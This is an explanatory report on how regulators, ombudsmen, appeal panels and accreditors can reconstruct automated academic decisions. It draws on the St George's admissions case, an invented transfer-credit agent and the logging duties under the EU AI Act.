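# Reconstructing Automated Academic Decisions: What Regulators, Accreditors and Appeal Boards Need, and What Stands in Their Way

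## Automated academic decisions and what it takes to reconstruct one

An automated academic decision is a decision about a student, an applicant or a researcher that software makes or materially shapes. The term covers marks, admissions, credit awards, findings of misconduct and grants. When a student appeals against such a decision or a regulator inspects it, somebody outside the process has to work out how the result came about. This reconstruction means recovering the decision pathway (the full sequence of inputs, retrieved documents, model outputs, rules and human acts that led to the decision) from records, tests and testimony. The reviewing bodies that do this work are regulators, ombudsmen, courts, universities' own appeal boards and accreditors (which certify that an institution or programme meets quality standards).

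### The St George's program

An early case is St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the initial screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, about three quarters of applicants were rejected at that stage, on the written form alone, while about 70 percent of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to match. By 1979, the program's gradings agreed with the selection panel's 90 to 95 percent of the time, and from 1982 it did all the initial screening.

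*A blot on the profession*, Lowry and Macpherson's 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes the method. The national application form had no question about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. The program turned this and the other details on the form into a single score, which determined who got an interview.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program by chance in November 1986. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an office where an administrator was running applications through it. He asked the administrator to set the applicant on the screen to male and Caucasian, and the score was 19, which meant an interview. He then asked for the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37, which meant a rejection. The next day Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke,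 wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law.

The commission's inquiry examined the rules themselves. IEEE Spectrum reports that the inquiry found a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average. In Collier's account points are added, so the two accounts disagree about which way the scale ran. The sizes agree, though, since 15 and three make 18, which is the gap between 19 and 37. The exact match is partly luck, because the three is an average, but a test at a desk and a formal inquiry reached much the same figure by different routes.

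Lowry and Macpherson estimate that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, as Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

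The reconstruction was possible because the program still existed, somebody could run it, and its rules were numbers that a person could read line by line. Yet the program had been in full use for four years before anyone outside the school examined it. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong, and that when the administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. The problem was also hard to see in the school's own statistics, because it admitted more ethnic minority students than most London medical schools. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* that 37 percent of the non-Caucasian entrants, against 11 percent of the Caucasians, had come in through clearing, the late round that fills leftover places once exam results are out. These students had the grades, and clearing bypassed the program.

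Lowry and Macpherson also concluded that the program added no new bias and merely reflected what the panel already did. The 90 to 95 percent match alone cannot establish this. If the program and the panel agreed on that share of individual applicants, they disagreed on 100 to 200 in every 2,000, and 60 unfair refusals could all be among those. Franglen's statement that he had derived the rules from past admissions is better evidence, though he made it while defending the program to a committee.

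### What universities automate now

Automated essay scoring is well established in two large international tests, the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language, according to Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, published the working paper in January 2026.

The American company EdVisorly sells a platform that evaluates admissions transcripts and recalculates grade averages. *3 Questions for EdVisorly’s Manny Smith* (Kim, 2026) reports the company's own figures of more than 100 partner institutions and 120,000 transcripts in six weeks at one of them, or nearly 3,000 a day. A reviewing body might face a similar volume if it had to examine a whole admissions round rather than a single complaint.

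Transfer credit is the recognition by one institution of courses a student passed at another. *Accelerating Transfer Success* (Sawyer, 2026) describes an AI workflow at the University of Louisville that reads transcripts, maps courses and audits progress towards a degree, cutting the process from weeks to minutes. *AI-Supported Credit Mobility* (Kilgore and Boeding, 2025) reports a survey in which 17 of 114 American institutions used AI somewhere in this work. At three of them the software recommended course equivalencies for a human to act on, at another three it made the decision without human involvement, and two more reported both. The survey shows that unattended decisions existed by mid-2025, but because only 6 percent of those invited responded, it is weak evidence of how common they were.

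Universities also use attendance, grades or behaviour to flag students who seem likely to fail. *AI Agents in Higher Education* (Burley, 2025) cites a 2012 survey in which 93 percent of four-year institutions had such an early-alert system. A flag may influence what an adviser does next, though it doesn't itself deny the student anything. Similarly, a detector's score can start a misconduct case, and a funder's software can sort grant applications before any reviewer reads them.

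### Four types of marking system

A reviewer can learn little about how software does a task from the task's name. Williamson compares four types of marking system that differ in ways that directly affect reconstruction.

| Type of system | Can experts fully interpret how it generates a mark? | Same response, same output every time? | Can its builders fully specify the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
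| "Classical" feature-based engine, trained on human-marked responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep neural network trained on human-marked responses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large language model fine-tuned on human-marked responses | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Generative AI based on a pre-trained large language model | No | Not necessarily | No |

A classical engine uses features of the text that its designers pick, such as vocabulary complexity, and combines them with a formula fitted to human examiners' marks. If the formula is simple enough, a trained person can see how much each feature adds to the mark. The St George's program worked similarly, using chosen characteristics and weights that Franglen adjusted until the output resembled the panel's. Williamson notes that designers of these engines can be tempted to include a feature with no bearing on what the exam is meant to measure, such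 as the length of an answer, because it can bring the marks closer to those of human examiners. Surnames may have had a similar effect at St George's, in which case a high rate of agreement would have been partly due to the bias.

A deep neural network also learns from marked responses but forms its own features, in layers that may hold millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Even its designers cannot follow how it combines these features. But it returns the same mark for the same answer, and its builders can list every response it learned from.

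Large language models lose that last advantage too. A company trains the model on a vast body of general text before anyone considers using it for marking. Fine-tuning means training it further on marked responses, and whoever does this controls the added data but not the original text. The generative type is not fine-tuned for marking. It receives a mark scheme in its instructions, perhaps with a few marked examples, and applies the scheme to each answer, so one system can in principle serve every subject. That is its main commercial attraction, but its marks are also the hardest to trace to anything an examiner decided. The same answer may receive a different mark on another run, because the model can produce different outputs from the same input. None of the four types may act as sole marker for a qualification that Ofqual regulates.

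The pathway may also start before the marking model. Most high-stakes exams in England are still handwritten, so software would have to transcribe a script before marking it. Williamson warns that transcription tools built on language models can replace the word on the page with a more common one, or "correct" what looks like a mistake. A candidate could then lose or gain a mark for something they never wrote, and even a faultless record of the marking stage would not show the error.

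### Four questions

Someone who asks a university to explain a decision may be asking what happened, whether it would happen again, why it happened, or whether it was justified. People often confuse these questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

To establish what happened, a reviewer needs a record of which documents went in, which version of the software ran, what came out and who approved it. Checking whether it would happen again requires a replay, which means running the same system on the same recorded inputs. Explaining why it happened requires finding which of those inputs made the difference, and the natural test is Collier's, which is to change one thing, leave everything else alone and watch the result. Judging whether the decision was justified requires a standard from outside the software, such as a statute, the university's regulations or a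 lecturer's opinion of two syllabuses.

At St George's there was little need to separate these. The program's code showed what the computer did with a form, that it would do the same with the next one, and the reason, expressed in points. Whether that reason was acceptable was a question under the Race Relations Act, and if Collier is right about the committee, people who had all the facts still got the answer wrong.

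With newer systems, reproducing a decision, explaining it and showing that it was correct are separate tasks. A deep neural network can produce the same mark on every run, but this does not explain the mark. A language model may give 61 on one run and 58 on the next, which shows that the mark is unstable but not which figure is fair. A refusal can be correct on the merits even if it resulted from a misread document. A good argument for a decision does not establish that the decision was based on it. People are prone to the same confusion about their own choices. Burley cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people who preferred a stocking because of its position confidently gave other reasons. Testimony from the staff involved therefore needs to be treated with as much care as the software's output.

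### An invented refusal of transfer credit

American colleges will soon have to answer such questions routinely. *Colleges Prepare for Credit Transfer Regulations* (Blake, 2026) reports that from July 2027 accreditors must ensure that colleges explain every denied transfer credit to the student in writing and offer an appeal. The decision must come before the student makes a nonrefundable financial commitment. The number of denials could be large, since students who transfer lose 43 percent of their credits on average, according to federal research Blake cites.

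Suppose, as an invented example, that a student moves from a community college to a university and asks for credit for a statistics course. The university handles such requests with an agent, an AI system that works through a task in several steps and chooses its own tool calls and searches. A tool call is a request to ordinary software, for instance to open a file or query a database. The language model inside the agent receives the task, asks for a tool call, receives the result and picks the next step, until it produces an answer. In the invented case the run goes as follows:

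1. The agent reads the student's scanned transcript and extracts the course title, the credits and the grade.
2. It searches the community college's website and retrieves a syllabus for the course.
3. It compares that syllabus with the ten learning outcomes of the university's own statistics course and counts six of them as covered.
4. It applies the university's credit rule, which asks for at least seven.
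5. It recommends refusal and adds a paragraph of reasons.
6. A credit officer sees the recommendation on a screen and clicks to confirm it.

The hypothetical refusal depends on a single learning outcome. An appeal board would want to know whether the agent read the transcript correctly, which year's syllabus it found, and whether the officer opened that syllabus before clicking. The agent might count seven outcomes if it ran again. It might have counted six because of a gap in the course, a vague phrase in the syllabus, or conceivably the name of the college, which the board could test by swapping in another name, as Collier swapped sex and race. A statistician at the university might judge the two courses equivalent whatever the count. The paragraph of reasons covers all of this in the same confident tone, and it is also the obvious text to paste into the letter that the new rule requires.

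Logs and traces are the records that matter most for the agent's part. A log is a time-stamped record that a system writes automatically as it runs. A trace is the set of linked log entries for one agent task, from request to result. Franglen's program applied the same fixed rules to every application, so its code was enough to show the steps it followed. An agent chooses its steps as it runs and could search differently for two students with the same course, so the reviewer needs the trace of the particular run. For the invented student, a good trace would contain, in order, the search terms, the syllabus text retrieved, the outcome-by-outcome comparison and the recommendation.

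Three organisations hold parts of the record in the invented case. The university has the transcript, the credit rule, the letter to the student and, in its student-records system, the officer's click. The software provider, which built the agent and sold it to the university, has the trace, the agent's standing instructions and the history of changes to its product. The model developer, whose general-purpose language model runs inside that product, knows which version of the model was used on the day and may keep its own logs. Developers do not always announce updates, as Williamson points out, so the provider may not know that the model has changed since. The syllabus is on the website of the community college, which had no part in the decision and can revise the page at any time.

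## What regulators, accreditors and appeal boards need to establish

A reviewing body seldom needs all the records that the university, the provider and the model developer hold. An exam regulator mainly checks whether a person judged the work, while a data protection authority checks whether the student was told accurately how the software used their data. An ombudsman examines whether the procedure was fair and does not reconsider the mark. The same decision can therefore satisfy one body and not another, and a university that keeps records only for its own appeal panel may have few of those a regulator needs.

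### The exam regulator

Ofqual oversees about 240 awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels. In September 2023 it told all of them that using AI as a sole marker breaks its rules, and Ofqual (2024) gives two reasons. The first is that the rules require a human judgement in marking decisions. The second is precautionary, since bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how software awards marks could make the results unfair. Better software might eventually address the second concern, but it would still not meet the requirement for human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* supports this point with Ofqual's definition of an assessor, "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

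Ofqual revised the policy on 16 July 2026, placing more emphasis on innovation and growth. It kept the policy's five objectives of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a post by an association of teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual's assurance that its "regulatory approach remains the same".

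The 2024 policy rules out AI as the sole marker, but it is much less clear whether software can mark first and have an examiner review the result. Williamson writes at one point that AI as "sole or primary marker" would not comply. Software that proposes a mark for every answer is arguably the primary marker, even if an examiner looks over each one. An awarding organisation could reply that a person who reviews marking is an assessor under Ofqual's definition. Williamson describes arrangements that might count as oversight, from human second marking of every response to experts who only monitor the statistics, but leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

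For an individual mark, the regulator would need to know who the assessor was, what mark they gave, and whether they gave it before or after seeing the software's mark. It is harder to prove that the assessor really exercised judgement. For a whole qualification, the regulator would need more evidence, because its conditions require assessors to apply the criteria accurately and consistently. Williamson warns that agreement with human marks does not by itself establish validity, which means that the marks measure what the exam is supposed to measure. The evidence has to come from the particular qualification, its candidates and its types of question, and more is needed as the software gains influence over the result.

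*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, argues for more room to experiment, with regulation developing alongside evidence from live use. It cites a project in which software agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 percent of the time across tens of thousands of responses, passed the less certain ones to people, and kept an audit trail for every decision. The audit trail is useful evidence that an exam body can record every mark at scale. The agreement rate is less reassuring, because the software and the benchmark still differed on up to 900 responses in every 10,000 and, as with the St George's program, the overall rate doesn't show whose responses those were.

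Appeals would also become harder. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received their mark. He warned that the present system, in which a student can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. This is presumably in part because a reviewer now checks how another examiner applied the mark scheme. If a model gave the mark, the reviewer would have no examiner's judgement to check and would in effect be marking the answer for the first time.

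### The data protection authority

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A university that relies on contract or consent must at least let the student express a view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

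Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the invented transfer case, a credit officer clicked to confirm the refusal. If the university were in the EU and that click was a real decision by a person, Article 22 would not apply, and the student would also lose the guaranteed right to information about the logic. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the agent's recommendation might count as the decision if officers almost always confirm it. An authority could test this by asking how often officers had departed from the recommendation.

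The leading ruling on what "meaningful" requires is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, but the score it disclosed indicated a very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

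A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert concluded that it had to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

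The Court of Justice defined the right differently, holding that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the test is whether the person can understand which of their data the software used, and how. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to Collier's test at St George's.

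So a university could not meet its duty just by sending the student the agent's trace. In the invented case, a sufficient explanation might be that the agent took the course title, credits and grade from the transcript, compared a particular year's syllabus with ten learning outcomes, found six, and recommended refusal because the rule requires seven. The university would list the four missing outcomes and add that finding one more would have reversed the recommendation. The student could then reply that the syllabus is from the wrong year. Much of this explanation concerns the syllabus, which is not personal data about the student, but the court reads "logic" broadly enough to include other data that the software uses alongside personal data.

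The word "actually" is why records are needed. A short explanation can be clear but false, and the authority can only find out by comparing it with the trace or with tests of the system. The authority therefore needs much more detail than the university has to give the student.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal one. The court rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* calls this private examination "in camera proceedings". CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated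 decision-making* (2025) summarises the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". A software provider's claim of secrecy should therefore not end a student's request, although an official, rather than the student, may check the explanation against the software.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right, which is broader in that it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using the AI system, here usually a university) takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The student can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the student must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.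 A student could cite the right to education in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Whether the system is high-risk may be harder to settle. The relevant list, Annex III of the Act, includes software that determines admission, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education a person can access, or monitors tests for cheating. It does not name transfer credit, so a student in the invented case would have to argue that the agent was evaluating learning outcomes or an appropriate level of study. The list also does not mention research grants.

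*Article 86*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. A July 2026 amendment kept the article's wording but postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027, so it is debatable how much a student can obtain under Article 86 before then.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the Article 86 right may have limited practical effect. The right covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent, as the GDPR often will. The argument seems correct for fully automated decisions. Article 86 could matter more when an officer confirmed a refusal with a click, because the GDPR right may not apply.

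### The ombudsman

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints from higher education students in England and Wales. The Higher Education Act 2004, quoted by the High Court in *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education*, excludes a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". Under the OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*, a matter counts as academic judgment only if the opinion of an academic expert is essential to it, as with a mark, a degree class or the adequacy of feedback. The OIA can examine the facts, how the university considered the evidence, whether its procedures were fair, whether it followed them, and any evidence of bias.

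The phrase "to the extent that" lets the OIA review some parts of a complaint and not others. If the invented refusal had happened in England, the OIA could not review whether the two statistics courses were equivalent, because that is a matter of academic judgement. It could review whether the agent had read the right syllabus, which is a question of fact, and whether the officer had followed the university's procedure.

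Applicants whom a university rejects cannot use the OIA, because they never became students there. An applicant rejected by the St George's program would still have to go to a court or another regulator today.

Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that universities risk losing the protection for academic judgement when they use AI in marking. The protection applies because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. Students cannot dispute that view, but they can dispute whether anyone formed one, because "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact. Universities usually answer that an academic checks the software's mark and signs it off. Dickinson replies that this saves time only if the academic does not really redo the thinking, in which case the judgement is no longer the academic's.

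This argument is persuasive about the process but less so about the mark. The OIA's definition depends on the kind of matter in dispute, and the quality of an essay remains a matter for experts even if a model marked it. The OIA could find that no qualified person had judged the essay and recommend that the university have one do so, but it could not decide that a 58 should have been a 65.

In a complaint described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an MBA student alleged, citing a detection tool, that AI had written part of their dissertation feedback. The university denied this and said that its markers followed a standard scheme and template. The OIA rejected the complaint and, Dickinson reports, thought it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than the tool's result. If AI had been part of the marking process, the marker's word would probably not have been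 enough, and the university would have needed records of what the software produced and what the marker changed.

When a university accuses a student of misusing AI, it has to prove the allegation on the balance of probability, according to the OIA's *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*. The university should consider a range of evidence and give the student all of it, including any detection report. Decision-makers should give clear reasons for the finding and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. The university should also keep reliable and accurate records of all meetings and proceedings so that an appeal can work properly. Ofqual similarly advises exam bodies to treat detection tools as sources of evidence and not as "sole determinants", according to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*.

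The OIA wrote its note for disciplinary cases, and the records it covers are mostly those of human proceedings. The note does not mention logs or traces, so a university could follow it fully and still be unable to show what an agent did.

### The internal appeal panel

The same note reports that the OIA still receives few complaints about AI, even though misconduct cases involving AI are rising within universities. Internal panels, whose members may have no technical training, therefore probably do most of the reconstruction.

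These panels can face the same limit as the ombudsman. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* agrees in principle with the OIA's position and defines academic judgement as the professional and scholarly expertise that staff and external examiners use to reach an academic decision. But a panel is part of the university and, if the rules allow, can send a case back to an academic for a fresh decision. In the invented case, it could give the two syllabuses to a statistician. If the statistician found that the courses matched, the student would get the credit without anyone having to work out why the agent counted six outcomes.

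Redoing the decision is often the quickest remedy, which is a fair argument against demanding a full reconstruction of every disputed decision. But it leaves the cause of the error unknown. If the agent had retrieved an out-of-date syllabus, it might have refused other students from the same college for the same reason, and those who did not appeal would still be without their credit. A panel that finds an error therefore needs enough of the record to judge whether the error was likely to recur. Redoing the decision is also less useful in misconduct cases, where the dispute is about what the student did months earlier.

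A panel would need the documents as the software received them, the software's output, the rule in force on the day and the officer's action. Universities already produce records this detailed for some human proceedings. In a misconduct case that the OIA describes, the panel had a complete transcript of the student's viva, an oral examination about the suspect assignment. A trace of the agent's run would be the nearest equivalent for the software's part in a decision.

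### The accreditor

An accreditor needs to know whether a college has a sound way of evaluating credit and whether the college follows it. It does not normally decide individual appeals.

In October 2025 the Council of Regional Accrediting Commissions, a group of American accreditors, issued a statement on AI in credit transfer evaluation. One member, the Higher Learning Commission, quotes it in *Accreditors Back Use of AI in Credit Transfer Evaluations*. The group encourages colleges to explore AI, partly because it may reduce the loss of credits, and says its use "does not conflict with accreditation standards, policies or practices". It supports systems that are "transparent, accountable, and unbiased". These requirements would be demanding if an accreditor asked for proof, but the quoted passages do not specify any records that a college should keep.

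ABET, which accredits programmes in engineering, computing and related fields, states that it will not prescribe "whether or how" institutions govern their use of AI. For its own reviews, qualified staff must verify all the information that a programme submits, and the programme should acknowledge any use of AI in preparing it. ABET therefore requires reliable evidence about a programme but does not ask how software treated individual students.

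The Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA) is an American association concerned with the quality of accreditation. In the association's *Can Accreditation Stay Human in an AI-Driven Future?* (2025), CHEA president Nasser Paydar suggests that accreditors could ask how an institution uses AI, who oversees it, and how it advances learning and the institution's mission. An institution could answer all of these questions with a well-written policy, without giving evidence about any individual decision.

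None of these statements requires the records behind individual automated decisions. Other accreditors may be stricter, since the United States alone has dozens.

The federal rule that Blake describes, under which colleges must give written reasons for every denied credit, will bring American accreditors closer to individual cases. An accreditor could check those reasons only by comparing each letter with the transcript, the syllabus and the trace, because a letter with a wrong reason can look exactly like a letter with a right one. Reading a sample of the letters alone would therefore not be enough, even if the sample included errors. If one letter in 20 gives a wrong reason, a random sample of 60 would very probably include at least one, since the chance that it includes none is 0.95^60, or just under 5 percent.

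There are good reasons to leave such matters to institutions. A small college that handles a few dozen requests a year by hand does not need the record system of a platform that reads thousands of transcripts a day. Accreditation reviews can be years apart, and a list of compulsory log entries might be out of date before the next one. Paydar warns against letting technology "reduce accreditation to a checklist", and such a list might well do that. Heavy record-keeping duties could also hurt students by discouraging colleges from using tools that might reduce the loss of credits.

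However, an institution that alone controls its records may not keep the ones that could embarrass it, and nobody can create them afterwards. St George's also relied on internal oversight, which failed, according to Collier. American students have no national ombudsman like the OIA and no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's right to an explanation, so the accreditor's check matters more than it would in Europe.

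Autonomy is a strong argument against telling colleges how to run their AI systems, but a much weaker one against asking them for evidence. An accreditor could pick 60 refusals at random and ask the college to show, for each, what the software read, what it recommended and who decided. The college would still be free to choose its own tools and procedures. If it could not produce this evidence, it would be hard to call its system "accountable", the term the regional accreditors themselves use.

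### The five bodies compared

The minimum evidence in the last column is an inference from each body's rules and statements. For the accreditor, it is more than the American bodies now request.

| Reviewing body | Question it has to answer | Unit examined | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam regulator (Ofqual) | Did a person judge the work, and are the marks valid and consistent? | A sample of marks from one qualification | The assessor's identity and mark; whether the assessor saw the software's mark first; validity studies for that qualification |
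| Data protection authority | Was the decision solely automated, and did the student get a true and intelligible explanation? | Usually one case | The explanation; the data used; a trace or test that confirms the explanation; how often staff depart from the software's recommendation |
| Ombudsman (OIA) | Did the university follow a fair procedure and reach a reasonable decision on the evidence? | One case | The rules in force; the evidence considered; reasons; records of meetings; who or what made the decision |
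| Internal appeal panel | Were the facts right, did staff follow the procedure, and is a fresh decision needed? | One case, then similar cases if there is an error | The documents as the software received them; its output; the rule applied; the officer's action |
| Accreditor | Does the institution have a sound process, and does it follow it? | A random sample of decisions | The written policy; the refusal letters; the records behind each sampled refusal |

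## What has to be recorded while the decision is made

An accreditor sampling 60 refusals and a panel hearing one appeal both depend on records saved when the decisions were made. In the invented transfer case, the syllabus page and the model may both have changed by the time anyone asks, and the credit officer will hardly remember one click among hundreds. Nobody can recover these things later, so the university and its software provider have to decide, before the first student applies, what the system will save.

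### The fields of the record

The record should begin with the files as the software received them. For the transcript, it should include both the scan and the text the agent extracted from it, because a reviewer can only detect a misread grade by comparing the two. The system should also store a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code.

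The provider needs to save the exact version of the model used, not just the product name, along with the settings and the agent's standing instructions as they were that day. One setting, the temperature, controls how random the model's choice of words is. Another limits how much text the model receives. If the software cut off the end of a long syllabus, the agent would have compared the courses without the last pages. The only sure way to find out is to save the full text sent to the model at each step.

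The system needs to save a copy of the syllabus page as it stood, not just its web address, along with the time of retrieval and the search results that the agent did not open. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI agents in general, called a decision artifact. It holds seven things: the request, the versions of the policies applied, the circumstances at the time, the options considered, the plan chosen, the options rejected with the reason for each, and the reasons for preferring the chosen plan. In the transfer case, an ordinary log might show that the agent opened a syllabus from 2023, while a decision artifact would also show if the search had returned a 2026 syllabus that the agent passed over.

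The record needs to include the request and complete response for each tool call, including failed calls. A download that timed out might be the only reason the agent used an older document.

The log needs both the text of the regulation in force and the form in which the software applied it, because the two can differ. When Chernov translated a set of published computing policies into machine-readable rules, the first attempt matched only 37 of 42 published verdicts. All five errors involved exemptions, which the rule format could not express properly. A university's credit rule could easily have an exemption too, perhaps for colleges with transfer agreements. Someone who found only "seven of ten outcomes required" in the log could not tell that the software had left the exemption out.

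When a person takes part in the decision, the system should save who acted, what the screen displayed, which documents the person opened and when, and what they changed. Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026), in *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, describe a record for exam questions written by a language model, which includes the model version, prompt, date and reviewers' actions. Instructors reviewed 100 of the questions that the software had marked as doubtful. They approved 38 unchanged, edited 41 and rejected 21. A record of only the final text would not show which of the accepted questions had been edited, so the system also has to keep the original output.

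The record should also exist before anyone acts on the decision, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues for decisions at AI companies. An objection logged afterwards shows that colleagues heard it, but not that it could have changed anything. For the credit officer, this means saving any comment before the letter goes out.

Finally, each entry needs the case number, its own number and the numbers of the earlier entries it is based on. If an agent opens two syllabuses and then records a count of six, a reviewer couldn't tell without these links which syllabus the count came from.

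A short record of the invented case might look like this:

| Step | Uses step | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Scan of the transcript and its hash; extracted text: Statistics I, 3 credits, grade B, spring 2026 |
| 2 | 1 | Search terms; three results; copy of the one page opened, a syllabus dated 2023; time of retrieval |
| 3 | 1, 2 | Model version; instructions, version 14; temperature 0; full text sent; answer: outcomes 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 covered, the other four missing |
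| 4 | 3 | Credit rule of 1 August 2026, at least seven of ten outcomes; six found; rule not met |
| 5 | 3, 4 | Recommendation to refuse; draft paragraph of reasons |
| 6 | 5 | Officer's name; recommendation displayed at 10:14:02; no document opened; confirmed at 10:14:09 |

A panel could see from the first three rows that the agent judged a 2026 course by a 2023 syllabus, which is a good reason to reconsider the refusal. The last row is in a different system from the others, so both systems must use the same case number for anyone to link their records. Someone also has to read the full text behind each row, which may run to many pages. The reasons in step 5 may not be what produced the refusal.

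### What the AI Act requires

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It also finds that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity. There is agreement that agents should leave an audit trail, but not yet on what it should contain, and the same is true of European law.

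Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. From 2 December 2027, it applies to the education uses listed in Annex III. The logs must serve three purposes, none of which is to explain an individual decision to the person it affected: to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and to help the deployer monitor it in use.

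Article 12(3) sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The log must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Education has no such list. If these four fields applied to the invented case, they would provide little more than the times, the source of the syllabus, the transcript and the officer's name. The model version, the instructions and the rule would be missing.

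A student could still argue that the Act requires more. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and if that purpose is to decide individual students' credits, a log that cannot trace an individual refusal does not seem appropriate. This reading is sensible, but a provider that logged only errors and version changes could still claim to have met the three purposes.

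Providers and deployers must both keep logs for at least six months, under Articles 19 and 26 respectively, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 26* limits the deployer's duty to logs "under their control", so in the invented case the provider would be responsible for most of the trace. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that sell into the EU market, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

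According to Help Net Security, a general-purpose model does not become high-risk just because somebody builds a high-risk system on it. The six-month duty therefore seems not to cover the model developer's own logs, which may be the best evidence of which version ran. This gives the provider a strong practical reason to save the version number with every answer it receives.

### Standards for logs

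Technical standards could supply some of the detail that the Act leaves out. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, issued a draft on AI logging called *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1). It has clauses on which events to log, how long to store the logs and how to protect them. The draft is "not specific to any particular sector", and according to its introduction it is meant to set requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged". That sounds more like a method for choosing fields than a list of them, so a university would probably still have to draw up its own list.

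The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard describes the logging itself, while the European one ties it to the AI Act, so that a company that follows the European standard can eventually be presumed to comply with the Act. In June 2026 the international text had reached its final draft, but the European one had only gone out for comment.

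If the logging standards are published on schedule, providers will have only about six months to adapt their products before Article 12 applies. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international standard. The presumption of compliance also depends on a standard being referenced in the EU's Official Journal. EN 18286, a quality management standard, was referenced there in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), but the logging standards have not been.

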